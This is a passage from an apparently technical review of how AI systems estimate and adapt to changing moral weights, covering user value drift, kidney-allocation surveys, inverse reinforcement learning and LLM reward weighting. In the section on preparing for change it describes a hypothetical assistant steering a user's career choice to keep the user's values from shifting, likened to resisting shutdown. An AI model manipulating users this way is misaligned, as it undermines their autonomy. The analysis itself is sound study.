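The agent took shorter routes after a deadline moved closer and avoided hazards more when they spread. This is good evidence that shifting the weights can help an agent finish a task. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the comparison agents almost never finished the maze, and agents with fixed weights did worse in the queue than agents acting at random. Success in the queue means getting the food, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent cut in line.

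The method infers what the agent should prioritize, which isn't the same as what a user values. Suppose the agent expects 8 points for energy and 2 for morality. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a predicted score of 7.4, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 2.6, so the agent adopts the weights that favor energy because they give it the higher score. Cao and colleagues recognize the danger of opportunistic changes and add training terms that keep the weights stable. But one of these terms discourages the agent from caring about objectives it can't currently achieve. That may be sensible in a maze, but an assistant built this way could stop caring about a user's privacy when privacy became hard to protect.

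### Preparing for the next change

Like the mining cart, the agent that Cao and colleagues trained estimates the future as if today's weights will last, so it can adapt to a change only after it happens.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant helps a user choose between two jobs, each with a two-year commitment. This year career has a weight of 0.8 and family 0.2. The user expects to have a child next year, after which the weights will swap. The demanding job scores 10 for career and 2 for family each year, and the flexible job scores 7 for both.

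| How the assistant judges the two years | Demanding job | Flexible job |
|---|---|---|
| By this year's weights throughout | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| By each year's weights, with the expected change | 12.0 | 14.0 |

As with the walk to school, foreseeing the change reverses the choice, here in favor of the flexible job.

But foresight can also give the assistant a motive to interfere. Suppose the demanding job would lead the user to put off having a child, so that the weights stay as they are. Under real-time reward, the demanding job then scores 16.8 again, and the assistant recommends it because it prevents the change. An assistant that ignores changes in its user has no reason to steer them, just as the agent that ignored future changes to its goal had no reason to touch the shutdown button. Natural shifts reward is a compromise that works here, though Derek's case showed that it doesn't always.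 It scores the second year by the weights the user would have had without the assistant, so the demanding job stays at 12 and the flexible one wins.

### Present values or earlier ones

Carroll and colleagues open with a user who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Following her current values respects her as the person who will eat the meal and live with the consequences. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps following his initial values, it will go on encouraging those patterns after he has begun to doubt them.

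The case for her earlier values is that she foresaw this moment and asked for help with it. If an assistant always follows the latest request, nobody can use it to keep a resolution. The latest request may also reflect a passing craving or the assistant's own persuasion. People can answer the same moral question differently on different days even without these influences, so a new answer doesn't prove that their values have changed.

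A third possibility is to follow the values she would hold on reflection. Some people already want different values from the ones they have. Pettigrew describes Giang, who cares only about serious things but would like to care a little more about frivolous ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky more ambitiously proposes serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody can reach such a state. An assistant would have to guess what the ideal user would say, and if it guessed wrong, it could override the real user.

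Parfit's story seems to favor earlier values, but much of its force may come from the peasants, who lose the land if Anna gives in. Suppose instead that the young Pyotr is a reactionary who makes her promise never to give the land away, and that he becomes a socialist in middle age. Many readers would now want her to break the promise, although the order of events and the form of the promise are the same. They seem to side with the better cause rather than the earlier self. An assistant that copied this judgment would be applying its own or its designer's view of which values are better.

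When an instruction affects only the user, they can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what would release the assistant from it. The user who wanted to eat better could tell the assistant to drop her instruction only if she asks again a week later. That would protect her from a craving, but it wouldn't help the young Pyotr, because his older self will still want the land a week later.

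## Estimating changing weights from people's choices

An assistant usually has to estimate a user's weights from the user's choices, and if the weights change it also has to estimate when.

A common way to turn choices into weights is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people have to say which of two patients, A and B, should receive the only available kidney. Each patient has a value for several features, such as years on the waiting list, and $\beta_k$ is the weight a person gives to feature $k$. The model assumes that

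$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_k \beta_k (A_k - B_k)$$

and the estimated weights are the ones that make the person's actual answers most likely. Their ratios describe the person's priorities, and their overall size describes how consistently the person acts on them. If someone picks A 90% of the time, doubling every weight raises that to about 99%, and halving every weight lowers it to 75%. A participant who is distracted for a day can therefore look like someone whose weights have all shrunk, even though their priorities are the same.

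### The same patients, days later

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public such questions in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analyzed answers from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of hypothetical patients described by eight features, including dependent children, past violent crimes, expected years of life gained and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order so that people wouldn't recognize them.

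On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. They were less consistent when the two patients scored nearly equally under their estimated weights, and people who considered more features were also less consistent.

The study follows a smaller one by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analyzed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. Participants went against their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs and 1% of the time or less on uncontroversial ones. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the controversial pairs in the second experiment the unusual answers took longer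 (13.7 seconds on average for one pair, against 9.1 for the usual answer). Accidental choices don't explain much either, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

A person's answers can change even when their weights don't. To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched.

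Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers don't determine anyone's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this disagreement by simulating a person who applied one fixed list of rules without mistakes. Models fitted to separate sessions agreed on only about 88% of pairs for this simulated person, and about 80% for a real person. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would appear even if the person never changed.

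The rest doesn't have to come from changing weights. The simulated person always answers the same question the same way, but a real person with constant weights who picks A nine times out of ten will give different answers 18% of the time when asked the same question twice. A simulated person with constant weights and a realistic amount of inconsistency would have been a better baseline.

Wavering of this kind wouldn't make sessions a week apart differ more than sessions a day apart, so the decline in agreement over time is the better evidence that something really changed. But the effect is weak. The correlation is −0.12, which means the time between sessions accounts for 1 to 2% of the variation in how the models' agreement ranks.

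### Revised judgments, tiredness and noise

Keswani and colleagues tried to tell a simplified or revised judgment from noise by measuring how many features each session's model relied on. If $p_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance, the measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With eight equally important features, $H$ is 2.08. If one feature has 65% of the importance and the other seven have 5% each, $H$ falls to 1.33. The researchers then split the participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how closely their session models agreed.

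| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, but started with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used many features, whose importance kept shifting |

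People in the top two rows simplified their decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired and taking a shortcut, or because they had worked out through practice what they thought mattered. The two-day gaps between sessions make tiredness somewhat less likely, since people should have recovered, but they could still have been getting bored with the study.

People in the third row seem to have weighed many features in much the same way each time but answered close calls inconsistently. The last row is the hardest to interpret. The total shift in these people's weights rose steeply from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74, but this total adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only go up. It would rise even if someone's weights were constant and their answers were noisy. These people also answered faster than those in the third row, which suggests their answers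 were noisier.

The reason a person's answers change determines which ones an AI system should learn from. Suppose a participant favors patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. If the participant changed their mind after reflection, the system should learn B. If they got tired, it should learn A from the early sessions. If the answers are noise around a constant judgment, it should pool them all, which gives A by three to two. Keswani and colleagues point to existing methods for giving recent choices more weight and for tolerating noisy ones, but a designer has to know why the answers changed before choosing between these methods.

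Researchers can't tell a tired participant from a thoughtful one by their choices alone, because the two can give identical answers in all five sessions. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without being inconsistent. Even when a person's values are known to have changed, it remains unclear whether an assistant should follow the earlier values or the later ones.

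People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for people in the first. The gap was 5 points when GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Part of the gap between groups is unavoidable, because if someone goes against their usual answer to a pair 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their weights will be wrong 20% of the time on that pair. If the weights change, a model should also become less accurate as it ages. This happened for people in the last row with models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

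These results come from laypeople making choices about imaginary patients over about two weeks. Larger changes may take years, and transplant doctors may waver less or for different reasons.

### A breakpoint in the questions

The session models can't locate a breakpoint within a session, and they treat every gap between sessions as a possible breakpoint. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2022) instead puts breakpoints into the reward function and estimates them together with the weights. One motivating example was the Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, which couldn't evacuate all its patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff went from putting the most vulnerable patients first to trying to do the most good overall.

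In their survey, a limited supply of a cure goes to six overlapping groups, including the elderly, caregivers and essential workers. The reward for a given state of affairs is

$$R = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i, c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the share of group $i$ that has received the cure, $w_i$ is the group's weight and $c_i$ is its threshold. More cures for the group earn a reward until its share reaches the threshold, and nothing after that. A respondent might put the elderly first until half of them are safe and then turn to caregivers. Because the share cured is part of the state, this is one unchanging reward function with breakpoints inside it.

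Each of 33 respondents answered 20 questions, choosing between two three-phase plans each time. After every answer, a program updated its estimates of the weights and thresholds and picked the next question to be as informative as possible. A question can reveal a threshold only if at least one plan gets near it. For example, if both plans cure less than half of the elderly, the respondent's choice can't show whether their threshold for the elderly is 50% or 70%.

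Chen and colleagues also had respondents explain every choice, and these explanations mostly agreed with the estimates. On average, caregivers had the highest priority while few people were cured. But 20 choices between two options provide little evidence about six weights and six thresholds, and the sample was too small for statistical significance. The model also assumes that a group's weight drops to zero at its threshold, so it can't represent someone who would still care half as much about the group after that point.

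### Many rewards for the same behavior

Each kidney question is independent of the others. Inferring rewards from people's behavior, a problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*, is harder when one choice affects what is possible later, as in the walk to school.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. The probability of an action, $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, is proportional to $e^{Q_t(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the worth of the action, including its later consequences. For any such behavior, the rewards that would produce it are

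$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

$\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$. The formula comes from equating two expressions for $Q$. The first is $\log \pi_t + \nu_t$, since the probability of an action is $e^{Q-\nu}$. The second is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Someone who watches the agent can estimate $\pi$ but cannot observe $\nu$. $\nu$ must be zero after the last step but can otherwise take any values, and each set of values gives a different reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. With 25 states and 50 steps, $\nu$ has 1,250 free values. If the reward may change at every step, observing more behavior cannot narrow them down.

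In the walk to school example, going alone beat company by 15.4 to 15 in year 1. Suppose we add 1 to both year 2 rewards for a practised child. The year 2 choice stays the same because both options gain equally. The year 1 total for going alone rises by 0.8, since going alone has an 80% chance of producing a practised child. If we also lower the year 1 reward for going alone from 6.4 to 5.6, its total returns to 15.4. Both sets of rewards lead to the same choices, so an observer can't tell whether the parent likes the walk itself in year 1 or cares more about having a practised child in year 2.

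Knowing the moral objectives in advance greatly narrows the possible rewards. Going alone without practice scored 6 for safety and 8 for independence, so any nonnegative weights that sum to 1 give it a reward between 6 and 8, which rules out 5.6. But this works only if the parent cares about these two objectives and scores them as the observer assumes.

### Working backwards to the fewest breakpoints

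Shehab and colleagues choose among the possible rewards by assuming that the reward changes as seldom as possible. A made-up example with single choices shows how their algorithm finds the breakpoints. Every day, a coordinator who never makes mistakes chooses between a patient who would gain more years of life and one who has waited longer. The weight of years gained is $w$ and the weight of waiting is $1-w$. Each day's patients have a tie point, the value of $w$ at which they would be equally deserving.

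| Day | Tie point | Who gets the kidney | What $w$ must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Longer wait | Below 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Longer wait | Below 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Longer wait | Below 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | More years | Above 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | More years | Above 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | More years | Above 0.6 |

The algorithm starts on the last day and extends the phase backwards for as long as one constant weight fits. A weight between 0.7 and 0.9 fits days 3 to 6, but only a weight below 0.6 fits day 2, so the algorithm places a breakpoint at the start of day 3. A single phase with a weight below 0.5 covers days 1 and 2, so there are no other breakpoints.

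This method never uses more breakpoints than necessary. Any other schedule that fits must have its last breakpoint on day 3 or later, so it has at least as many days left to fit. The same reasoning applies at every earlier breakpoint, so no schedule can reach day 1 with fewer phases. In the full problem, the algorithm tests a phase by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and it finds where the phase must end by repeatedly halving the range of possible dates. It therefore finds the exact answer quickly, although problems of this type are often very hard.

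The choices in the example fit more than one answer. The breakpoint could be at the start of day 3, 4 or 5, and the algorithm always returns the earliest date. The weights are known only within a range. A weight that rose steadily from 0.4 on day 1 to 0.9 on day 6 would also fit every choice, in which case there was no sudden change on day 3.

A single mistake can also create a breakpoint. If the coordinator had picked the patient with the longer wait by mistake on day 6, $w$ would have to be below 0.6 that day, and the algorithm would add a phase for it. Shehab and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error around each estimated probability when they work from a limited number of observations.

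They tested this on a five-by-five grid in which a simulated agent moved for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. The table gives averages over ten sets of random rewards.

| Runs observed | Breakpoints found | Match with the true phases (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Eight million runs contain 400 million choices, while a participant who finished the kidney study made 300. The algorithm had more to estimate, with a separate reward for each of 125 combinations of state and action, whereas the kidney models had only eight features. Still, nobody will observe anywhere near 400 million moral choices by one person. With less data, the margin of error grows, so more schedules fit and the algorithm finds fewer breakpoints. It never found more than the true number in these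 tests, so two phases in a small dataset are better read as "at least two".

Assuming few breakpoints gives a schedule people can read and check, and it suits cases where an outside event changes the standard, such as a declared hospital crisis. The assumption is misleading if the weights drift. It is also a poor fit for someone who alternates between two outlooks, because every return counts as another breakpoint even though there are only two sets of weights.

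### Smooth drift or a few intentions

Other methods replace this assumption. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) assumes that the weights of a few goals drift smoothly. A second method from Shehab and colleagues assumes only that all the rewards combine the same small set of objectives, and lets the weights vary freely.

Shehab and colleagues compared the few-objectives method with the smooth-drift method on an agent that was rewarded for being at home and at a source of water, with weights that drifted randomly. They learned the rewards in an open grid and then tested how well these predicted the agent's behavior in a grid with barriers. On a scale where the true reward scored −1.25 and higher is better, the few-objectives method also scored −1.25. Smooth drift scored −1.35, worse than a constant reward at −1.32, even though the weights did drift. In a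 grid with squares that tended to trap the agent, smooth drift did better than a constant reward but still worse than the few-objectives method.

A third family of models assumes that an agent switches between a few *intentions*, each with its own constant reward. The models differ in what triggers a switch. In the simplest, the probability of each next intention depends only on the current one. Another model, SWIRL, also uses the agent's location and recent history, but the number of states grows quickly as the history gets longer. In a maze with 127 positions, a history of just two positions requires 127² = 16,129 states.

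*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small neural network that summarizes the whole history. Its model, PRISM, alternates between estimating how likely each intention is at each step, given the history and the action taken, and re-estimating each intention's reward, counting each step in proportion to that likelihood.

The first test of PRISM used a simulated agent that gets frustrated. The agent heads for a goal, and each time it hits a barrier, its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. A model based only on the current intention can't track how many barriers the agent has hit. PRISM predicted the agent's behavior best, and its estimate of the current intention switched sharply after repeated barriers. It recovered the rewards only slightly better than the simplest switching model, with average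 errors of 2.40 for the goal and 5.60 for giving up, against 2.51 and 6.12. A model with one constant reward had the lowest error of the three for the goal, 2.06, but the highest for giving up, 6.74.

The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that led to the water, one that led home and one that spread over the rest of the maze. On moves it hadn't trained on, PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL scored −0.73, which is roughly equivalent to giving the mouse's actual next move a probability of 52% and 48% respectively.

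Sheng and colleagues chose the number of intentions themselves. The fit kept improving as they added intentions, for both the mice and recordings of people steering a robot arm.

| Intentions | Score for mice | Score for robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The researchers used three phases for the mice, partly because each additional phase brought a smaller gain and partly to match earlier work. For the robot arm they used four (approaching, grasping, carrying and idling) because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. They also penalized rapid switching in the mouse model, but not in the others. The number and length of the phases therefore depend partly on what the researchers found easy to understand. An analyst estimating moral weights this way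 would have a lot of freedom, because it is easy to call almost any segment a "fairness phase" or an "efficiency phase".

### When behavior changes but the weights don't

An agent may switch intentions without changing what it ultimately wants. Someone steering a robot arm to move a cup wants the cup moved the whole time, and reaching and grasping are steps toward that. The mice could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had reason to leave after drinking even if it still wanted water just as much. A reward machine or an enlarged state could describe both cases with one fixed reward.

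Similarly, an analyst studying hospitals who leaves out the number of free ventilators may mistake a rising shadow price for a change in weights. Before concluding that anyone's values changed, an analyst needs to rule out changes in what was available and in what people believed.

Even a correctly estimated breakpoint only describes what people did. Suppose a transplant committee stopped giving weight to past crimes in March and started giving weight to obesity in June. The algorithm would detect both changes in the same way. But the committee might have had good reasons for the first change and acted on prejudice in the second, and a system that copied the latest weights would copy the prejudice too.

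Chen and colleagues asked people for their reasons after every question, which helps, but people may not know how they decide. At the end of the kidney study, the participants with the steadiest answers tended to name more features than their choices seemed to depend on. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing people where their answers conflict. Someone who gave the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Thursday could then say which answer they stand by and why, and others could judge whether the reason is good.

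## Language models: weights that change in training, in a single answer and across a dilemma

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers can change the weights on its objectives while they train it or while it writes an answer, and in both cases they can read the weights directly. A model's moral priorities can also seem to change as a dilemma gets worse. In that case, an observer can only infer the priorities from the model's choices, as with the people in the kidney study.

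### Weights that change during training

In reinforcement learning, engineers have a model write several answers to each question, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When there are several objectives, the score is usually a weighted sum of them, and the weights stay fixed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, compared fixed weights with two methods that adjust the rewards during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on mathematics problems and rewarded it for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

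One method keeps the weights a person has chosen and multiplies the whole weighted sum by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where $\Delta HV$ measures how far the latest version of the model extends the best trade-offs found so far. With no extension the multiplier is 0.5, and with a large one it approaches 2. All three objectives get the same multiplier, so the ratios between them never change. In effect, the model takes bigger training steps after it makes progress.

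With half the weight on accuracy, this method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% under REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, and slightly improved brevity and clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. Under GRPO, a popular alternative, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with half the weight on accuracy. This gain is harder to explain because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, which should cancel most of the effect of a shared multiplier.

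The other method does change the ratios. After each step it applies

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

and scales the weights to sum to 1. The gradient $\nabla J_i$ is the adjustment to the model that would improve objective $i$ fastest, and $\eta/\mu$ sets the speed of change. An objective gains weight if the model still has a lot to learn about it and if learning it helps with the others. In a constructed example, the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for brevity. The values of $I_i$ are then 6, 3 and 1, and with $\eta/\mu$ at 0.1, equal weights become about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

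In the real runs, the weight on brevity soon fell from a third to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising. The model had quickly learned to be brief and found accuracy harder.

This method needed unusual training settings, and fixed weights mostly did worse under those settings than in the first experiment. The fixed weights in the next table are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for brevity and clarity.

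| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, changing weights | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, same experiment | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, first experiment | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE, changing weights | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| REINFORCE, fixed weights, same experiment | 75.5% | 1,361 | 0.825 |
| REINFORCE, fixed weights, first experiment | 77.8% | 676 | 0.985 |

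Models trained with changing weights clearly outperformed those trained with fixed weights in the same experiment, and they reached their best results about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly seventy. They roughly tied with models trained on the first experiment's fixed weights under GRPO. Under REINFORCE, their answers were more accurate than those models' answers, but much longer and less clear.

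He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, propose a cheaper rule, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting. It looks at how much each reward varies within the current batch of answers, relative to its average:

$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are the standard deviation and mean of reward $k$. Suppose four answers score 0.96, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98 for correctness and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 for format. The plain sums are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98, so the first answer, the only one with any score for format, ties with the second. The rule gives format about 99% of the weight, so the first answer scores highest by a wide margin.

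He and colleagues tested the rule on a task where models call software tools. Under GRPO, a small model's accuracy was 32.6% with equal weights, 33.4% with the gradient method and 33.5% with the new rule. The rule improved a model twice the size by less than 0.1 points. On a summarization task, it raised the average score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. A training step took 69 seconds with equal weights, 70 with the new rule and 180 with the gradient method. They evaluated each model four times, but that doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest gains could be chance.

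These schedules are meant to help the model learn, and need not express a view that one value matters more at one time than at another. Correctness loses weight once the model is good at it, so that training can move on to what the model hasn't yet learned. The weights depend on progress in training, and the finished model doesn't contain the schedule.

The schedules can still affect which trade-offs the finished model makes. The method of He and colleagues lets designers multiply each learning weight by a fixed priority. But if correctness had ten times the priority of format in the example above, format would still count about twelve times as much as correctness in that batch. Correctness would regain weight if it got worse, though perhaps not before training stopped. Lu and colleagues also found that with two other models, shorter answers were less accurate, and changing the weights helped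 little. If one of the objectives were safety, the designer would have to test the finished model's priorities rather than infer them from the weights.

### Weights that change within one answer

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, leave the model as it is and change the weights as it writes. The user describes some objectives in words, such as expertise and accessibility, and gives each a target weight. Before each new token, the method scores how well the text so far serves each objective:

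$$R_k = \beta \sum_j \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid c_k)}{\pi(y_j)}$$

$\pi(y_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_j$ after the question and the earlier tokens. $\pi(y_j \mid c_k)$ is the same probability when the model also has an instruction to pursue objective $k$, and $\beta$ is a constant. A token raises the score if the instruction makes it more likely. The method then chooses the working weights that minimize

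$$\sum_k w_k R_k + \tau\, D_{KL}(w \,\|\, w^{\text{target}})$$

The first part favors whichever objective is behind, and the second penalizes distance from the target weights. ($D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions.) The solution is

$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{target}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}$$

Suppose both targets are fixed at 0.5, expertise has a score of 2 and accessibility has a score of 1. With $\tau$ at 1, the value Luo and colleagues used, the working weights are 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility, so the choice of the next token favours accessibility. If the two scores become equal, the working weights return to 0.5 each.

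To choose the token, the method mixes the model's predictions under each separate instruction in proportion to the working weights, then combines the result with the model's prediction under all the instructions at once. Eighty small updates then move this mixture further from the model's prediction without instructions, with a penalty for moving too far from the original mixture.

When $\beta$ and $\tau$ are equal, the rule amounts to dividing each weight by the probability that its instruction gave to the token just written. An objective loses weight when the answer favors it, which is the reverse of Critch and Russell's rule, where principals gain weight by predicting what happens.

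The target weights have limited influence. With targets of 0.8 and 0.2, the working weights become equal once the first objective leads by about 1.4 points, however long the answer is. If the scores run into the tens, a relatively small lead is enough to cancel the four-to-one preference. The model's combined instructions also include the targets, which may help. The scores for different objectives also may not be comparable, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't show they are.

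They tested the method on 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. The next table gives the average of the answers' lowest scores.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 1.69 | 2.34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 2.00 | 3.23 |
| Best competing method | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| MATO | 2.25 | 3.42 |

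The changing weights account for only part of this gain. In a test on an even smaller model, holding the weights at their targets lowered the worst score from 1.87 to 1.80. Without the eighty updates, it lowered the score more, from 1.83 to 1.62.

In a separate test, Luo and colleagues varied the target weights of helpfulness and humor. Their method followed the targets better than other methods that need no training, though methods that train the model gave smoother control. Their method also took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as the fastest trained models.

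The user's standard stays the same throughout the answer. If an explanation of quantum physics becomes simpler halfway through, that is because it was too technical up to that point.

### Priorities across an escalating dilemma

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas, each with five steps of rising difficulty. In one, the model takes the role of someone short of money who finds a wallet full of cash. A stranger demands the wallet, and then another person says the money is for a child's medical treatment. That person turns threatening, and finally a police officer asks for the wallet. At each step the model chooses between two actions after seeing the earlier steps and its own earlier choices.

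Three language models each labeled every action with one of six values, and the majority label was used. Human evaluators accepted about 80% of the labels in a sample. A model's score for a value runs from −0.5, if it never picks the action with that label when one is available, to +0.5, if it always does. These are some of the larger shifts over the five steps.

| Model | Value | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
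| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Fairness | +0.026 | +0.182 |
| GPT-4o | Liberty | −0.232 | −0.164 |
| GLM-4-Air | Loyalty | −0.232 | −0.314 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | Sanctity | +0.020 | −0.083 |

Gemini went from choosing the fair action about 53% of the time to about 68%. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 for every model at every step. Most models kept the same order of values, with care first, then fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty, although sanctity briefly passed fairness in some.

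The larger jumps that Wu and colleagues report are in how the models rank against one another. On fairness, Gemini rose from eighth to second and Mistral fell from third to sixth. When models have similar scores, small changes can move them many places, so these jumps don't show that any model reordered its values. Direct comparisons between values are better evidence of reordering. Llama chose loyalty over sanctity 22% of the time at the first step and 59% at the last.

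Wu and colleagues conclude that the models don't rely on stable moral principles, partly because the models' preferences appear to be circular. But the DeepSeek-V3 results they cite aren't circular. The model chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness 52%, which ranks care first, sanctity second and fairness third.

New facts can change a model's choices even if its weights are fixed. Suppose a model gives fairness a weight of 0.6 and its own safety a weight of 0.4, and refusing to give a stranger the wallet gains 5 points of fairness. If refusing also loses 2 points of safety, the model refuses, because the weighted gain of 3 exceeds the weighted loss of 0.8. If the stranger's threats raise the loss to 10 points, the weighted loss becomes 4 and the model hands the wallet over. The shadow price of a ventilator changed the choices of a hospital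 with fixed weights in the same way.

The scores can also change because different values conflict at different steps. For example, a model might always pick care over loyalty but pick care over fairness only half the time. It would score +0.5 on care if every dilemma were between care and loyalty, and 0 if every dilemma were between care and fairness.

The other explanation is inconsistency, which is common in people's moral choices too. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested models on closely related cases, keeping the scenario and the ethical theory fixed, and found inconsistency rates of up to 78% in the most extreme settings. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant text could change individual models' preferences for particular values, though the direction of the change varied between models.

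A good control would keep the facts of the last step constant and vary only the history. Some copies of the model would see the original steps in order, some a different history, and some only a neutral summary of the relevant facts. If all the copies made the same choice, and it differed from the model's choice at the first step, the new facts would be the likely cause. If their choices varied with the history, something other than the facts would be influencing them. The experimenter would also have to repeat each question and swap the order of the options to measure how much the answers vary when the facts and history stay the same.

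Wu and colleagues also showed each step on its own, and report that the choices became more focused on care and less coherent with one another. But this removes the facts given in earlier steps as well as the history, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The story also continues the same way whatever the model chooses. In the third step of the wallet dilemma, the model is told that it decided to find the owner itself, even if it has just chosen to hand the wallet to the stranger.

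Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these dilemmas on models from 2026, but newer experiments provide parts of the control. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) held the decision and the options fixed and varied only an account of earlier moral conduct. This changed the choices of most of the eight models, and good deeds generally had a larger effect than bad ones. Attributing the same deeds to someone else weakened the effect in four models. In *TPvG* (2026), models kept much more money, at the expense of a duty not to harm, when they decided in stages than when they decided all at once. People showed broadly the same difference.

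Time spent in conversation may matter less. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with assigned values through repeated conversations. By its stricter measure, values drifted in 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. The measure may miss some drift because it compares the first two conversations with the full record, which includes them.

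In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the most direct test of sensitivity to facts. They rewrote each of 100 statements in seven versions that strengthened one relevant property step by step. A model with coherent preferences should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one when each competes with the same alternative. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller model, passed in 74.3% with reasoning. The test is strict because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and some dips may be noise.

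The wallet story could be rewritten in the same way, so that only the danger increases from step to step. A model that gives up the wallet to avoid a punch should also give it up to avoid a knife. If it gave up the wallet whether or not it had seen the earlier steps, fixed weights and growing danger would be enough to explain the change.

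## Changing weights and fixed utility functions compared

A weight schedule known in advance and a fixed utility function can lead an agent to the same choices. A fixed utility function is a single ranking of whole courses of events that doesn't change once the agent has started. Courses of events include dates, so the ranking can give a safe walk to school more weight in year 1 than in year 2. But the two are equivalent only in the behavior they produce, and even that depends on how much the agent remembers.

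### What a reward can express

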